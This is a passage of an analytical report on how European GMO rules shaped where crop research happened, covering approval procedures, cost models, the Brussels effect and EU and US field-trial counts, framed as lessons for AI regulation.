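# European GMO rules, the relocation of research, and the lessons for AI regulation

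## What the European rules require, and what they are said to have caused

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a living thing whose DNA people have altered using laboratory methods. In farming it is nearly always a crop plant. Europe has had common rules for GMOs since 1990. A developer needs one permit to plant a modified crop outdoors and another, much harder to get, to sell it. European farmers grow very little of any modified crop, although European livestock eat a lot of imported modified soy.

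According to one common account, Europe lost its GMO research because of these rules. Hundleby and Harwood, plant scientists at the John Innes Centre in Norwich, give a strong version of this account in *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* (2018). They describe Europe as historically at the forefront of GM crop research and attribute the 90% fall in its field trials between 2010 and 2016 to the European Union's attitude to growing the crops. Opponents of strict AI rules draw on the same history when they warn that laboratories will leave. But the 90% figure covers only trials in Europe, so it does not show whether anyone took up the work elsewhere.

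The rival account is that Europe set standards that others followed. In this pattern, known as the Brussels effect, foreign companies adopt EU rules worldwide to keep access to a large market, or foreign governments copy them. Hundleby and Harwood also give some support to this account, though they deplore the effect. Countries that export to Europe have to plan around its slow import approvals and pay to keep unapproved crops out of their shipments, and European reluctance may be holding back poorer countries with more to gain. They support these claims more with argument than with measurement. Trump, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *The worsening divergence of biotechnology*, instead expect influence to come from countries that adopt a technology early, attract investment and talent, and then shape global trade and regulation to suit themselves. They base this on a general theory of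 national attitudes to risk and say little about which countries copied others' GMO laws.

Both accounts could be true at once. Europe might have lost research and still have influenced what other countries planted.

### Transgenic and gene-edited plants

The main EU law on GMOs is *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). It defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. In practice, whether the rules apply depends largely on the technique, because one annex lists methods that count as genetic modification and another lists exempt methods. The most important exemption is mutagenesis, which for decades meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and picking out useful random mutations.

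A transgenic plant carries inserted DNA, usually from another species. The best-known European example is MON810, an insect-resistant maize that the American company Monsanto made with a gene from a soil bacterium. A gene-edited plant has targeted changes to its own DNA. Breeders mostly make these with CRISPR, in which a guide molecule leads a cutting protein to a chosen place in the genome. The cell repairs the cut, sometimes with an error that switches a gene off. EU law calls such methods "new genomic techniques". They can also insert foreign DNA, but they rarely do. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti report that 92% of the edits in a database of published studies are small changes of the kind that silences genes. Standard tests generally cannot tell these from natural mutations, which makes any rule on imports harder to enforce.

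### One crop, three stages

European GMO law is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity before anyone has proven harm, in this case by requiring approval in advance. The directive's preamble justifies this on the grounds that released organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects may be irreversible. Trump and colleagues point out that some risks come to light only through research and use, so a government that insists on evidence first may prevent anyone from gathering it. The EU addresses this with a "step by step" principle, under which developers loosen containment gradually and each step supplies the evidence for the next.

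Amflora, a potato from the German chemical company BASF with altered starch for industrial use, is a useful example because it reached the end of the approval process. A developer starting on a similar potato under the present rules would face the following requirements.

The rules are light at the laboratory stage. The EU's law on contained work, *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), covers only micro-organisms, such as the bacteria that laboratories use to carry a gene into a plant cell. Users must notify the national authority before using premises for such work for the first time. The directive also sorts the work into classes by risk, with containment to match. In the lowest class, where the risk is negligible, later experiments on the same premises need no new notification. National law covers the potato plants themselves, and all but seven of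 the countries in the European Commission's *Experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2023) had extended their national rules to modified plants and animals.

Few governments reported trouble with this. Public consultations mainly concerned the two highest risk classes. Finland wanted lighter notification duties for the lowest class, and Ireland suggested bringing that class into line with ordinary worker-protection rules, which require no notification. In Spain and Finland, however, notifications for plant research slowly declined while those for medical research grew. Plant scientists may have been put off by the harder stages ahead, or medicine may have been the more attractive field, but the Commission's report does not show which.

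**The field trial.** To plant the potato outdoors, the developer must apply to the authority of the country where the field is. EU law calls the application a notification, but the developer may not plant without written consent. The application contains an environmental risk assessment and a technical dossier on the plant, the site, the surrounding ecosystem, monitoring, waste treatment and emergency plans. The authority has 90 days to answer, not counting time spent waiting for missing information. It must also consult the public, which can add up to 30 days. Other member states receive a summary and may comment, but they have no vote. The location goes into a public register.

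This burden is heavier for breeders than the 90-day limit suggests. Zimny (2023) explains in *Regulation of GMO field trials in the EU and new genomic techniques* that the consent covers only the variety or breeding line named in the application. Breeders cross plants and select among the offspring, so a successful season can produce plants that the consent does not cover. The directive allows a lighter procedure for kinds of GMO that regulators already know well, but Zimny found that no one had yet used it.

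A national authority cannot approve a genetically modified crop for sale or cultivation on its own. The developer submits the trial results, a fuller risk assessment, a monitoring plan and a proposed label. The authority has 90 days to write an assessment report, which goes to the European Commission (the EU's executive) and every other member state. Any of them may object within 60 days, and if an objection stands, the decision moves to the EU level. Consent lasts at most ten years, and the seller must monitor the crop throughout.

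Crops for food or animal feed go through a related procedure. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific body for food risks, assesses the application, and the Commission then drafts a decision for the member states to vote on. Approval requires a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states in favor and their populations. If there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, it goes to an appeal committee for a second vote. If that vote is also inconclusive, the draft returns to the Commission. Hundleby and Harwood stress that an application with a favorable scientific opinion still has to go to a vote.

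Amflora, a potato developed by BASF, shows how long approval can take. Its application carries a Swedish file number from 1996. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, found it still pending in September 2003, and the Commission approved it in 2010. BASF later withdrew the potato, citing a lack of market acceptance, and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States. An EU court then annulled the approval in 2013 because the Commission had not submitted a revised draft to the member states.

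Regnault-Roger and colleagues say that developing a crop under these rules often costs several tens of millions of euros, on top of the cost of the tests that any new plant variety must pass. They conclude that only large multinationals can afford it. They do not separate the cost of European approval from the cost of data that the same company would need for other countries.

The stages also differ in whom they bind. Laboratory and trial rules apply only to work done in Europe, so a developer can avoid them by working elsewhere. Approval for sale is a market-access rule that also covers imports, so an American company that sells soybeans to Europe needs it just as a Belgian one does. This approval is the most expensive part of the system, and moving the laboratory to Missouri does not avoid it. A company that wants to sell seed to European farmers also cannot do all its testing abroad, because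 the directive requires trials in ecosystems that the crop could affect. But a company that no longer plans to sell seed to them has little reason to run trials in Europe.

### How the law took shape

The European Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted its first common GMO rules in April 1990. One directive covered contained work with micro-organisms, and another, Directive 90/220/EEC, covered field trials and sales. The second took effect in October 1991, and for some years products were approved under it, including MON810 maize in 1998.

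Approvals stopped after October 1998. In June 1999, the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend all applications until the EU had a stricter law that also covered labeling and traceability. According to Lheureux and Menrad, Germany and Belgium joined them in October 2001. The moratorium lasted until 2004, was never a law, and applied only to marketing. Field trials stayed legal, but applications for them dropped steeply, which Lheureux and Menrad attribute to the blocked market and to public rejection of GMOs.

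The stricter law was Directive 2001/18/EC, which replaced the 1990 directive on 17 October 2002. The European Parliament's *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (2001) records that the Council, where national governments vote, adopted it in March 2001 with the French and Italian delegates abstaining. The new directive kept the division between trial permits and marketing permits, but it wrote the precautionary principle into its first article, put a time limit on first consents and made monitoring after sale compulsory. Companies with unfinished marketing applications had three months to bring them up to the new standard.

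Two regulations of September 2003 completed the system. Regulation 1829/2003 set up the procedure for approving GM food and feed, with EFSA assessing the applications. Regulation 1830/2003 required sellers to label GMOs and trace them along the supply chain, though accidental traces of an approved GMO need no label up to 0.9%. Approvals resumed in 2004, nearly all of them for import.

The deadlock over cultivation continued. Nine countries, among them France, Germany and Italy, effectively banned MON810 on their own territory, several of them under a safeguard clause meant for new scientific evidence of risk. EFSA judged every use of that clause scientifically unfounded. In 2015 the EU let each government restrict or ban cultivation without giving scientific reasons. Opponents could then have allowed the crop in the countries that wanted it while banning it at home, but when its renewal came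 before the appeal committee in 2017, 14 states voted against, eight voted in favor and six abstained. Farmers in Spain and Portugal went on planting it under the old consent, which stays valid while the renewal is pending.

Gene editing raised the question of whether the exemption for mutagenesis covered it. Sweden's Board of Agriculture thought it covered a laboratory plant edited with CRISPR, once the researchers had bred out the editing components. German regulators took a similar view of a herbicide-resistant canola from the company Cibus, and campaign groups challenged them. On 25 July 2018 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a French case that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record, so gene-edited plants were regulated GMOs. Zimny points out that the rules fit these plants awkwardly, because the trial application requires details of inserted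 DNA that many of them do not contain. A regulation of June 2026 will ease the rules for many gene-edited plants, but according to the European Commission it applies only from July 2028.

The United States passed no special GMO statute and instead divided the work among three agencies under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture handles certain modified plants as potential plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency handles plants that produce pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration handles food. Lheureux and Menrad describe one practical difference. If a breeder crosses two approved modified plants, the EU treats the result as a new GMO that needs its own authorization, whereas American regulators require no new risk assessment if they have already found each trait safe. By 2018 the United States had also decided not to regulate edited plants without new genetic sequences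 more strictly than the products of mutagenesis. Unlike in the EU, no vote by governments follows the scientific review, but American developers still face regulators. In 2003, for example, the Department of Agriculture tightened its permit conditions for trials of crops that make drugs or industrial chemicals.

### Relocation, cancellation and redirection

"Lost research" can describe three outcomes. Relocation means research stops in one country and continues in another, as when a company closes its potato program in Germany and a team in Iowa carries it on. Cancellation means research stops and nobody takes it up elsewhere. Redirection means research stays where it is but shifts to products for other markets, as when a Belgian laboratory keeps its staff and works on soybeans for Brazil.

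Relocation, cancellation and redirection are very different results for a government worried about a technology's risks. Relocation leaves the amount of activity worldwide about the same but puts it under another country's rules, while cancellation reduces the total. After redirection, the work continues where European inspectors can check it, although the product never reaches European farmers. The three also leave different evidence behind.

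| | Field trials in Europe | Laboratories in Europe | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Fall | Lose staff and spending | The same crop and trait reappear, on a similar scale |
| Cancellation | Fall | Lose the project, and perhaps its staff | No matching project appears |
| Redirection | Fall, because developers test crops where farmers will grow them | Keep staff, papers and patents, but change crops or traits | Trials of crops designed in Europe increase |

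The number of European field trials declines in all three rows, so the 90% drop that Hundleby and Harwood cite is compatible with any of them. A rise in trials abroad does not show which row is right either, because other countries were expanding their own research in the same years and would have run more trials whatever Europe did. Tracking particular projects, teams or budgets across borders would give better evidence. Even then, one company can fit two rows if it keeps its laboratory in Ghent and moves its trial plots to Illinois.

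## What economic theory predicts about rules and the location of research

A company with an idea for a new crop chooses where to do the research and which countries to develop the product for. A rule can change one choice but not the other, so a country can lose products without losing laboratories, or the reverse.

A simple formula keeps the two decisions apart. The value of a project is

V = Σₘ (pₘ × Rₘ − Aₘ) − Cₛ

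Here m stands for a market, such as the EU or Brazil, and s for a research site. The chance of approval in a market is p. R is the revenue there after approval, discounted because money that arrives later is worth less today. A is the cost of seeking approval, which the company pays whether or not it succeeds. Σ means the company adds up the bracket over every market it enters. C is the cost of research at the chosen site, including any cost of moving there. The company skips markets where the bracket is negative, picks the cheapest site, and goes ahead only if V is positive.

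Market-access rules apply when a product is sold in a territory, and they change p, R and A. Place-based rules apply when the research happens in a territory, and they change C.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a firm with a laboratory in Belgium expects discounted sales of 50 in the EU and 80 in the United States. Research costs 60 at either site, and moving the laboratory to Illinois would cost 10. At first, approval is certain and free everywhere. The project is worth 50 + 80 − 60 = 70, and the firm stays in Belgium.

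Suppose the EU adopts a market-access rule that halves the chance of approval and adds an approval cost of 30. European sales are now worth 0.5 × 50 − 30 = −5, so the firm drops the European product. It has no reason to move its laboratory, because the rule would apply equally to a crop designed in Illinois. The Belgian staff carry on with a crop for American farmers, which is redirection. If American sales had been worth only 55, they would not have covered the cost of the research, and the firm would have cancelled the project.

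Now suppose the EU does not restrict sales but adopts a place-based rule that adds 15 to the cost of research in Belgium. Moving costs 10, so the firm moves and keeps selling in Europe. If moving had cost 20, it would have stayed and paid the 15.

This division does not hold when research has to be done near its market, as crop trials must. A maize variety has to be tested under the soil, day-length and pest conditions of the region where farmers will grow it. Suppose that running trials across an ocean from the laboratory adds 15 to the firm's costs. While the firm serves both continents, it pays this wherever the laboratory is. Once the market-access rule has ended the European product, all the trials are in America, and the firm can save 15 by spending 10 to move its laboratory there. It therefore moves, even though the rule does not regulate research.

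| Case | Value if the firm stays | Value if it moves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 70 | 60 | Stays and sells in both markets |
| Market-access rule | 20 | 10 | Redirection |
| Market-access rule, American sales worth 55 | −5 | −15 | Cancellation |
| Place-based rule | 55 | 60 | Relocation |
| Market-access rule, with trials tied to the market | 5 | 10 | Relocation |

Being close to the market matters more for some stages of research than for others. Beghin, This and Jones (2024), in *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes*, reproduce average costs that the consultancy AgbioInvestor collected from BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta. Finding a useful gene and building the DNA to insert cost about $21 million, while breeding the trait into commercial varieties and testing them over a wide area cost $29 million. A firm that gives up on European farmers therefore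 has good reason to move its trial plots, but much less reason to move its gene-discovery laboratory.

Most applicants for EU approval need no European trials. *Analyzing Regulatory-induced Economic Challenges on the Adoption of Transgenic Crops* (Smart, 2022) found that 97% of applications were for food, feed or industrial use, for which developers could cite trials they had run elsewhere.

### What approval costs

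AgbioInvestor estimates that a new GMO trait costs $115 million in total, including $43.2 million (38%) for regulatory testing and registration. About a decade earlier, another consultancy estimated $136 million in total and $35.1 million for regulation. The cost of approval therefore rose while the other costs of developing a trait fell. Both consultancies worked for CropLife International, the industry's federation, and both assumed that the developer wants to plant the crop in two countries and export it to at least five. Neither gives the cost of approval for Europe alone.

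*A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) gathered 49 academic estimates of the cost of getting one GM trait approved in one market and found an average of $7.8 million. For insect-resistant maize, the estimates are about the same for the United States ($6.8 million to $14.8 million) and the EU ($6.9 million to $14.5 million).

But the numbers probably don't measure what each regulator adds to the cost. The maize estimates come from a single research team, and its ranges for China, Japan and the Philippines are identical to the last thousand dollars. Smart quotes the same team's compliance cost for this kind of maize as $7.1 million to $15.4 million, barely more than the range for any single country. This is probably because most of the money buys one package of safety tests, which the developer then submits everywhere. Phillips and Williams call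 their work provisional because the estimates may not be independent of each other.

If that reading is right, a company that already wants American and Japanese approval saves little money by forgoing European approval. The "several tens of millions of euros" that Regnault-Roger and colleagues attribute to the European rules would also seem too high for an import approval, though cultivation trials would add to the cost.

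Applications to import or process a GM crop differ from applications to cultivate one more in their chance of approval, p, than in their cost. Of 65 applications in Smart's European data, 62 had won approval by December 2015, nearly all of them for import or processing. The data cover only crops that had completed a risk assessment, so the chance at the outset was lower, but p was still high for an importer that persisted. For cultivation, p was close to zero after 1998, and a developer who expected that had no reason to apply, even if the fee was low.

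Companies make the same calculation about small markets that have no ban. If a developer earns $10 per hectare planted, as Phillips and Williams assume, it would not recover even the lowest likely regulatory cost within ten years in each of at least 40 maize-growing countries. Regulators in those countries may never have refused a crop simply because no developer applied.

### What the approval clocks count

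Smart, Blum and Wesseler calculated approval times. American crops whose developers entered the system between 1998 and 2015 took 2,467 days on average to be approved, up from 1,321 days for those whose developers entered earlier. The European average was 1,763 days. Europe appears faster on these averages, and Beghin and colleagues cite this work as showing that American delays had overtaken European ones.

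American and European approval times cover different stages. The American measure runs from a developer's first request to run a field trial until the Department of Agriculture releases the crop from regulation, so it includes years of trials. The European measure runs from the developer's application to a member state for marketing approval until the Commission's decision. The trials, often held in America, are over before the developer applies. Smart calls a direct comparison of the totals "theoretically flawed" for this reason.

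The fairest comparison covers 26 crops that went through both systems. The American review of the finished application took 686 days on average, and the matching risk assessment in Europe took 995. European regulators were slower even though the United States had already approved all 26. Europe also has a political stage after the assessment. This stage has no American counterpart and averaged 594 days across all European applications. According to industry figures in the OECD's *Biotech startups in Europe* (2026), approval takes up to six years in the EU, 1.8 years in the United States, one year in Australia and five months in Canada. The American figure is close to 686 days, so it probably also excludes field trials.

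Part of the gap comes from how regulators deal with applicants. *OECD Paper Compares Regulatory Environments for Biotechnology and Biosolutions* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that American developers can discuss and negotiate data requirements before they apply, while European developers have less chance to do so and regulators later ask them for more data.

### Why delay can matter more than fees

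Delay enters the formula through R. At the 4% discount rate that Beghin and colleagues use, revenue that arrives four years late loses about 15% of its value. The loss is larger if the product has a limited life, because sales at the end of that life do not make up for those missed at the start.

Beghin and colleagues estimate the combined effect of cost and delay when gene-edited plants are regulated as GMOs rather than as ordinary new varieties. In their first case, based on a survey of experts, approval takes five years and $9 million under GMO rules, compared with one year and $2 million under ordinary ones. To break even, the plant has to earn $3.41 million a year under GMO rules instead of $1.37 million. Across three cases, GMO treatment raises the discounted cost of a project by 63 to 76% but multiplies the break-even revenue by about 2.5 to 2.8. Break-even revenue rises more than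 cost because of the longer wait and because Beghin and colleagues assume that buyers take up GMOs more slowly. Some of the burden therefore comes from consumer reluctance, which would remain if the EU relaxed its rules.

In that first case, a project that would earn $2 million a year is viable under ordinary rules but not under GMO rules. This predicts that crops with small markets will be lost, while soybeans and maize survive.

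Work on Philippine crops that Phillips and Williams summarize also found that delay reduced benefits more than compliance costs did. A fourfold rise in the cash cost of compliance lowered the net benefit of the new crops by only 1 to 7%, while a one-year delay lowered it by 12% for insect-resistant rice and by 36% for a virus-resistant tomato. However, these figures count gains to farmers and consumers as well as to the developer, who bears only part of the loss and decides where to work based on that part.

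The formula also treats markets as separate, which is wrong for bulk grain. In the 1990s Monsanto and the German company AgrEvo had herbicide-tolerant canola ready for North American farmers before Japan had approved it. Waiting for Japan would have delayed its North American launch by two years. The companies instead kept the unapproved canola in its own supply chain, which was worth more than C$100 million by one estimate in Phillips and Williams. A slow regulator in an importing country can reduce what a crop earns in countries that have already approved it.

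If a firm cannot recover the loss elsewhere, it may do less research. In *The Dynamic Impact of Exporting on Firm R&D Investment*, Maican, Orth and colleagues modeled twelve Swedish manufacturing industries and found that trade restrictions lower both the return to research and firms' spending on it. In *New plant engineering techniques, R&D investment and international trade*, Marette, Disdier and colleagues (2022) found a comparable result for a hypothetical gene-edited apple facing import bans. Both results come from simulations, but in each, research can decline without moving to another country.

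### Pollution havens and the Porter hypothesis

The economics of environmental rules offers two rival predictions. The first, the pollution haven hypothesis, is that trade lets polluting industries concentrate in countries with lax rules. The effect should be strongest where compliance is a large share of costs and firms can move cheaply. Applied to GMOs, the hypothesis predicts that strict European rules will push research abroad.

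The pollution haven hypothesis applies to rules on laboratories and trials, but much less to rules on approval for sale. A steelmaker that leaves a strict country can usually ship its steel back there, because the pollution rules apply to the factory. But a seed developer that leaves Europe still needs European approval to sell its crop there. Europe's laboratory rules are also fairly light, so any departure of laboratory research would need another cause.

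Trials can be hard to move as well. In the French grapevine case that Beghin and colleagues worked out, GMO rules add about $2 million to a project that would otherwise cost $2.6 million. Roughly 80% of the addition pays for greenhouse and field work, including eight trial sites instead of three and protection against people who destroy GMO plots. A vine for French growers needs trials in France, so the breeder can't avoid most of the extra cost by moving to California. The breeder is more likely to cancel the project or return to conventional breeding.

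The economist Michael Porter proposed the Porter hypothesis in 1991 and developed it with Claas van der Linde in 1995. They argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules push firms to find better methods, and that the gains can offset some or all of the cost of compliance. Firms that adapt early also get a head start if other countries later adopt similar rules. Applied to crops, the hypothesis predicts that European researchers would stay and become leaders in techniques that satisfy European regulators.

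Porter's argument depends on rules that set a goal and let firms choose how to reach it. European GMO law regulates mostly by technique and leaves approval to a vote, so a firm that makes a safer GMO can't count on a reward. In the United States, some techniques escaped review because they left no DNA from plant pests in the crop. Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) report in *The Competing Policy Paradigms of Agricultural Biotechnology* that small companies and public institutes took up these techniques, possibly to avoid the cost of regulation. The US rules did steer innovation, but toward techniques the law didn't cover rather than toward lower risk. The EU court's 2018 ruling on gene editing removed most of the incentive to do the same in Europe.

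### When European rules should spread

In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) set out the five conditions under which one jurisdiction's standards spread through markets alone. GMO crops meet some of them better than others.

- The market must be large. Europe is a major buyer of animal feed, so exporters of soy have a strong reason to comply. It matters less to a company whose crop stays in its home country.
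- The regulator must be able to write and enforce detailed rules. Europe meets this condition for transgenic crops, but less well for gene-edited ones, which are hard to detect.
- The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, which the GMO rules are.
- The target must be inelastic, meaning that it can't escape by moving. European consumers stay where they are, so anyone who wants to sell to them must obey. Capital and research projects can leave.
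- Production must be non-divisible, so that making one version for Europe and another for everyone else costs too much. Seed is easy to divide, since a company can sell a variety in Brazil and not in Germany. Harvested grain is harder, because farmers, elevators and ships mix it.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) restates the fourth condition in terms of demand. If compliance makes a product more expensive or worse and customers stop buying it, companies may leave the market instead of complying. European demand for GMO crops was inelastic for animal feed, because livestock farmers needed imported soy, but elastic for food, because many shoppers could easily avoid products with a GMO label. So the theory predicts that exporters would seek European approval for feed crops and that food companies would often drop GMO ingredients.

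The same theory predicts that Europe has weak influence over research, because developers can move their trials elsewhere but can't move European consumers. A developer could stop testing in Europe and still hold back a new soybean from American farmers until Europe had approved it for import. Whether foreign governments also copied the rules is a separate question, since they can do so for reasons unrelated to grain markets.

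### Who gains from strict rules

Graff and colleagues argue that firms shape regulation as well as respond to it, and that strict rules can suit the companies already in the market. For example, insect-resistant crops reduce spraying, so a company that sells insecticide but no GMO seed loses sales when governments approve these crops. Two of the same researchers, Graff and Zilberman, had asked in 2004 whether Europe's GMO policy partly reflected the interests of its chemical industry and politically influential farmers. Europe also had relatively few inventors in crop biotechnology, and therefore few domestic companies to argue for it.

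Established GMO developers can gain from costly approvals too. In the formula, a costly approval raises A for everyone, but it also raises R for a firm that can afford it, because fewer rivals follow. Graff and colleagues call this advantage a "control right" and illustrate it with insect-resistant cotton in India, where Monsanto and its partner Mahyco sold the only approved version from 2002 to 2006. Graff and colleagues found no Indian patent in force on the gene, so seed companies could legally breed it into their own cotton, but every new variety needed approval. Repeating the safety tests would have cost millions of rupees, so nearly all of the companies paid Monsanto for access to its data.

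Consumers have little reason to object to crop regulation, and few will study it, because each has little to gain. Graff and colleagues estimate the gain from insect-resistant crops at less than $2 a year for each American, although the total is more than half a billion dollars.

The Indian case is good evidence that approval can work like a patent. The European argument is weaker because its evidence of influence is who stood to gain, not documented lobbying that changed the law. BASF sold pesticides but still spent more than a decade seeking approval for the Amflora potato. The large developers have also paid for studies of how much regulation costs them, which would be odd if they were content with the regulation. They may want a barrier high enough to stop small rivals but not so high or unpredictable that it stops them too.

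If Graff and colleagues are even partly right, the weakness of Europe's crop-biotechnology industry was a cause of its strict rules as well as a result of them. Some of the differences between Europe and the United States would then have existed before the rules, so a comparison of the two would overstate the rules' effect.

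## What the field-trial registers show

Anyone who wants to plant an unapproved GMO outdoors has to tell a government first, so field trials leave a public record that laboratory work does not. The American register begins in 1985 and the European one in 1991. Most claims about Europe's lost research rest on these two registers, including the 90% fall that Hundleby and Harwood cite.

### How the EU register counts

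When a national authority receives a notification, it sends a summary to the European Commission, whose Joint Research Centre adds it to a database. Each entry gives a reference number, a country, a date, the applicant and a line about the purpose. SeedQuest, a seed-industry news site, reproduced a batch of entries from March 2009. In one, the American company Pioneer notified Spain of a four-year program with one modified maize. Monsanto had two Danish entries for the same day, both for variety testing of the same type of herbicide-tolerant maize.

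Notification counts are a poor measure of how much planting took place. In 1991–2001 the average notification ran for 2.6 years and almost 60% named a single site, according to Lheureux and Menrad. For October 2002 to 2007, the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* gives averages of 3.8 years and 5.8 sites. A company's program with dozens of maize fields can count as one notification. So does a University of Leeds trial of worm-resistant potatoes with nine plants to a plot, described in *Transgenic Potatoes for Potato Cyst Nematode Control Can Replace Pesticide Use* (Green, Wang and colleagues, 2012).

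National practice also affects the count. Spain's total is higher because it requires a new notification every year. To allow for such differences, the European Commission's review multiplies the number of years by the number of sites in each notification. The ranking at the top stays the same, with Spain accounting for about 43% of these "site-years" and France 22%, compared with 39% and 17% of the notifications.

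Finally, not every notification leads to a trial. Zimny reports that developers filed 915 notifications between October 2002 and September 2022, and that authorities had approved 680. Even an approved trial may not happen, as with a British trial of oilseed rape in 2003. Lheureux and Menrad assumed that every trial ran for its full term, so their figures are closer to an upper limit on activity than a measure of it.

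### Two collapses

Lheureux and Menrad counted 1,687 notifications for modified plants from 1991 to 2001. The yearly number peaked at 254 in 1998 and fell to 61 in 2001, a drop of 76%. The peak figure comes from Peter Mitchell's article in *Nature Biotechnology*, which the campaign site GMWatch reposted as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003). Mitchell reported a drop of 87% because he used an estimate of 33 for 2002 as his endpoint. A later version of the register lists 56 for that year and puts the peak at 264 in 1997. Some published counts also include organisms other than plants, which raises the 2001 figure from 61 to 88. These differences don't change the overall picture, but they explain why authors give different percentages for the same decline.

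Notifications then recovered to 111 in 2007. About 31 of these came from countries that had joined the EU since 2004, mainly Romania and Hungary. Notifications from the older members still rose from 56 to about 80.

The second collapse began in 2010. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim 2020) counted 868 notifications from 2002 to 2018, excluding those that applicants withdrew. The yearly number fell by 89% over the last eight years of that period and was about 10 in each of the last five. Zimny found the same break, with an average of about 81 a year in the first decade of the new directive and about 10 a year in the second. The 90% fall between 2010 and 2016 that Hundleby and Harwood cite is part of this second collapse, which started more than a decade after the moratorium did.

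The trials that remained were small. A quarter of the 101 experiments notified in 2013–2022 had plots of less than 0.065 hectares, about the size of two and a half tennis courts. Zimny calculated an average of 0.4 hectares, excluding a dozen unusually large trials and two others, in Sweden and Spain, with declared areas close to or above 1,500 hectares. Over the twenty years, Spain received 416 notifications, or 45.5% of the total, while France, Sweden and Germany had around 8% each.

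### Why trials fell when the trial rules had not changed

The moratorium covered only marketing approvals, and the rules for trial permits stayed the same until October 2002. Trial notifications nevertheless fell by three-quarters. Developers now had less chance of ever selling their crops to European farmers, so the first collapse points to lost market prospects much more than to the burden of trial permits.

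The mix of applicants supports this reading. Large companies made 65% of notifications in 1991–2001 but only about 35% in 2003, while the share from research institutes rose from 16% to around half. Applied to the yearly totals, these shares imply that notifications from large companies fell from about 165 at the peak to 20-odd, while those from institutes fell only from about 40 to 30. These estimates are rough because they apply a ten-year average to a single year, but the difference between the two declines is too large for that to explain. If paperwork had been the problem, universities and small firms should have given up first, since large companies can handle it most easily.

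Comparing countries gives a second check, because every member state worked under the same directive. Italy received 272 notifications in 1991–2001 and the United Kingdom received 209. From October 2002 to the end of 2007 they received six each. Spain received 180 in the first period and 162 in the second, which was half as long, so its yearly rate rose. Spain was also the only EU country where farmers were already growing a modified crop on any scale, about 25,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize. Market prospects may not fully explain Spain's higher rate, because its annual filing rule inflates its figures and its government was friendlier to the technology than most. But the text of the directive can't explain why trials nearly vanished in Italy and held up in Spain.

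Some other explanations remain:

- **A worldwide slump.** American releases were 1,071 in 1998 and 1,083 in 2001, according to the yearly figures in Fernandez-Cornejo, Wechsler and colleagues (2014), in *Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*. There was a dip in between, but nothing like Europe's fall. One part of the European decline does have a counterpart in America. Trials of crops with altered quality, such as modified starch or oils, were losing ground on both sides of the Atlantic, and in Europe this started in 1995, before the moratorium.
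- **Public hostility.** Opposition to GMOs grew in the same years, and the register can't separate its effect from the moratorium's. Shoppers who refuse a product also destroy its market, though, so much of this explanation is a version of the first one. Vandalism is different, because it makes the trial itself more expensive.
- **Waiting for the new law.** Joyce Tait, who directed a research center on genomics at Edinburgh University, told GMWatch's source, Mitchell, that companies had "obviously been holding off" until the new rules arrived. In that case some of the missing trials were only late.
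- **Stricter officials.** National authorities could have applied an unchanged directive more severely. The counts of notifications would not reveal this directly, since they include applications that officials later refused, but developers who expected a refusal might not have applied.

The new directive, which took effect in October 2002, made trial permits no easier to get, and in some respects harder. Yet CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*, a notice on the EU's research news service, reported that the EU expected another surge of trials now that the law was settled. In 2004 a Commission report still described a "steep decline" in most member states, according to an article reposted as GMWatch's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004). But marketing approvals resumed that year, and trial notifications roughly doubled between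 2002 and 2007. By then large companies made almost 80% of them, and 81 of the 111 in 2007 were for maize, the one major crop that European farmers could already plant in modified form.

So companies came back when the market seemed to be reopening, despite the stricter permit rules, but public institutes did not. Their share fell to 15%, or about 17 notifications in 2007, and the permit burden is a better explanation for this decline. Institutes rarely expect to sell anything, so a closed market matters less to them, while a heavy application takes a larger share of a small budget. Green and colleagues complain that the directive requires much the same data for a small research trial as for a large trial of a product close to launch. They were applicants themselves and held one of only nine consents that the United Kingdom issued in 2002–2009. The European Commission's review accepts permit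 costs as a possible cause, but also suggests that researchers may have lost interest as genetic modification stopped being new.

The crops changed along with the applicants. Developers tested 68 plant species under the old directive and 31 under the new one up to 2007. Oilseed rape fell from 21% of notifications to 3%, and sugar beet from almost 16% to about 1%. The drop in the number of species roughly matches the break-even calculations for small markets, but oilseed rape and sugar beet are large crops in Europe, so their decline needs another explanation. Both can cross with wild relatives there, which makes approval for cultivation harder to win.

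The second collapse is harder to explain. It too began without a change in the EU's trial rules, as the same directive had applied since 2002. The 2015 law allowing national cultivation bans can account for very little of the fall, because the total had already dropped to around 10 a year by then. The law may still have directly affected trials in some countries, as Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues (2024) say in *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*. American releases were also declining, from 932 in 2007 to 665 in 2012, which suggests that part of the cause lay outside Europe.

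### Putting Europe and the United States on one scale

American trial figures look much larger than European ones partly because the two systems count differently. An American developer needs a new notification or permit each year, while a European notification covered 2.6 years on average. Multiplying the European count by this average gives "trial-years", a unit much closer to the American one. The result is about 660 trial-years for 1998 (254 × 2.6) and about 159 for 2001 (61 × 2.6).

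| Year | EU notifications | EU trial-years | US releases | EU trial-years as a share of US releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 254 | about 660 | 1,071 | 62% |
| 2001 | 61 | about 159 | 1,083 | 15% |
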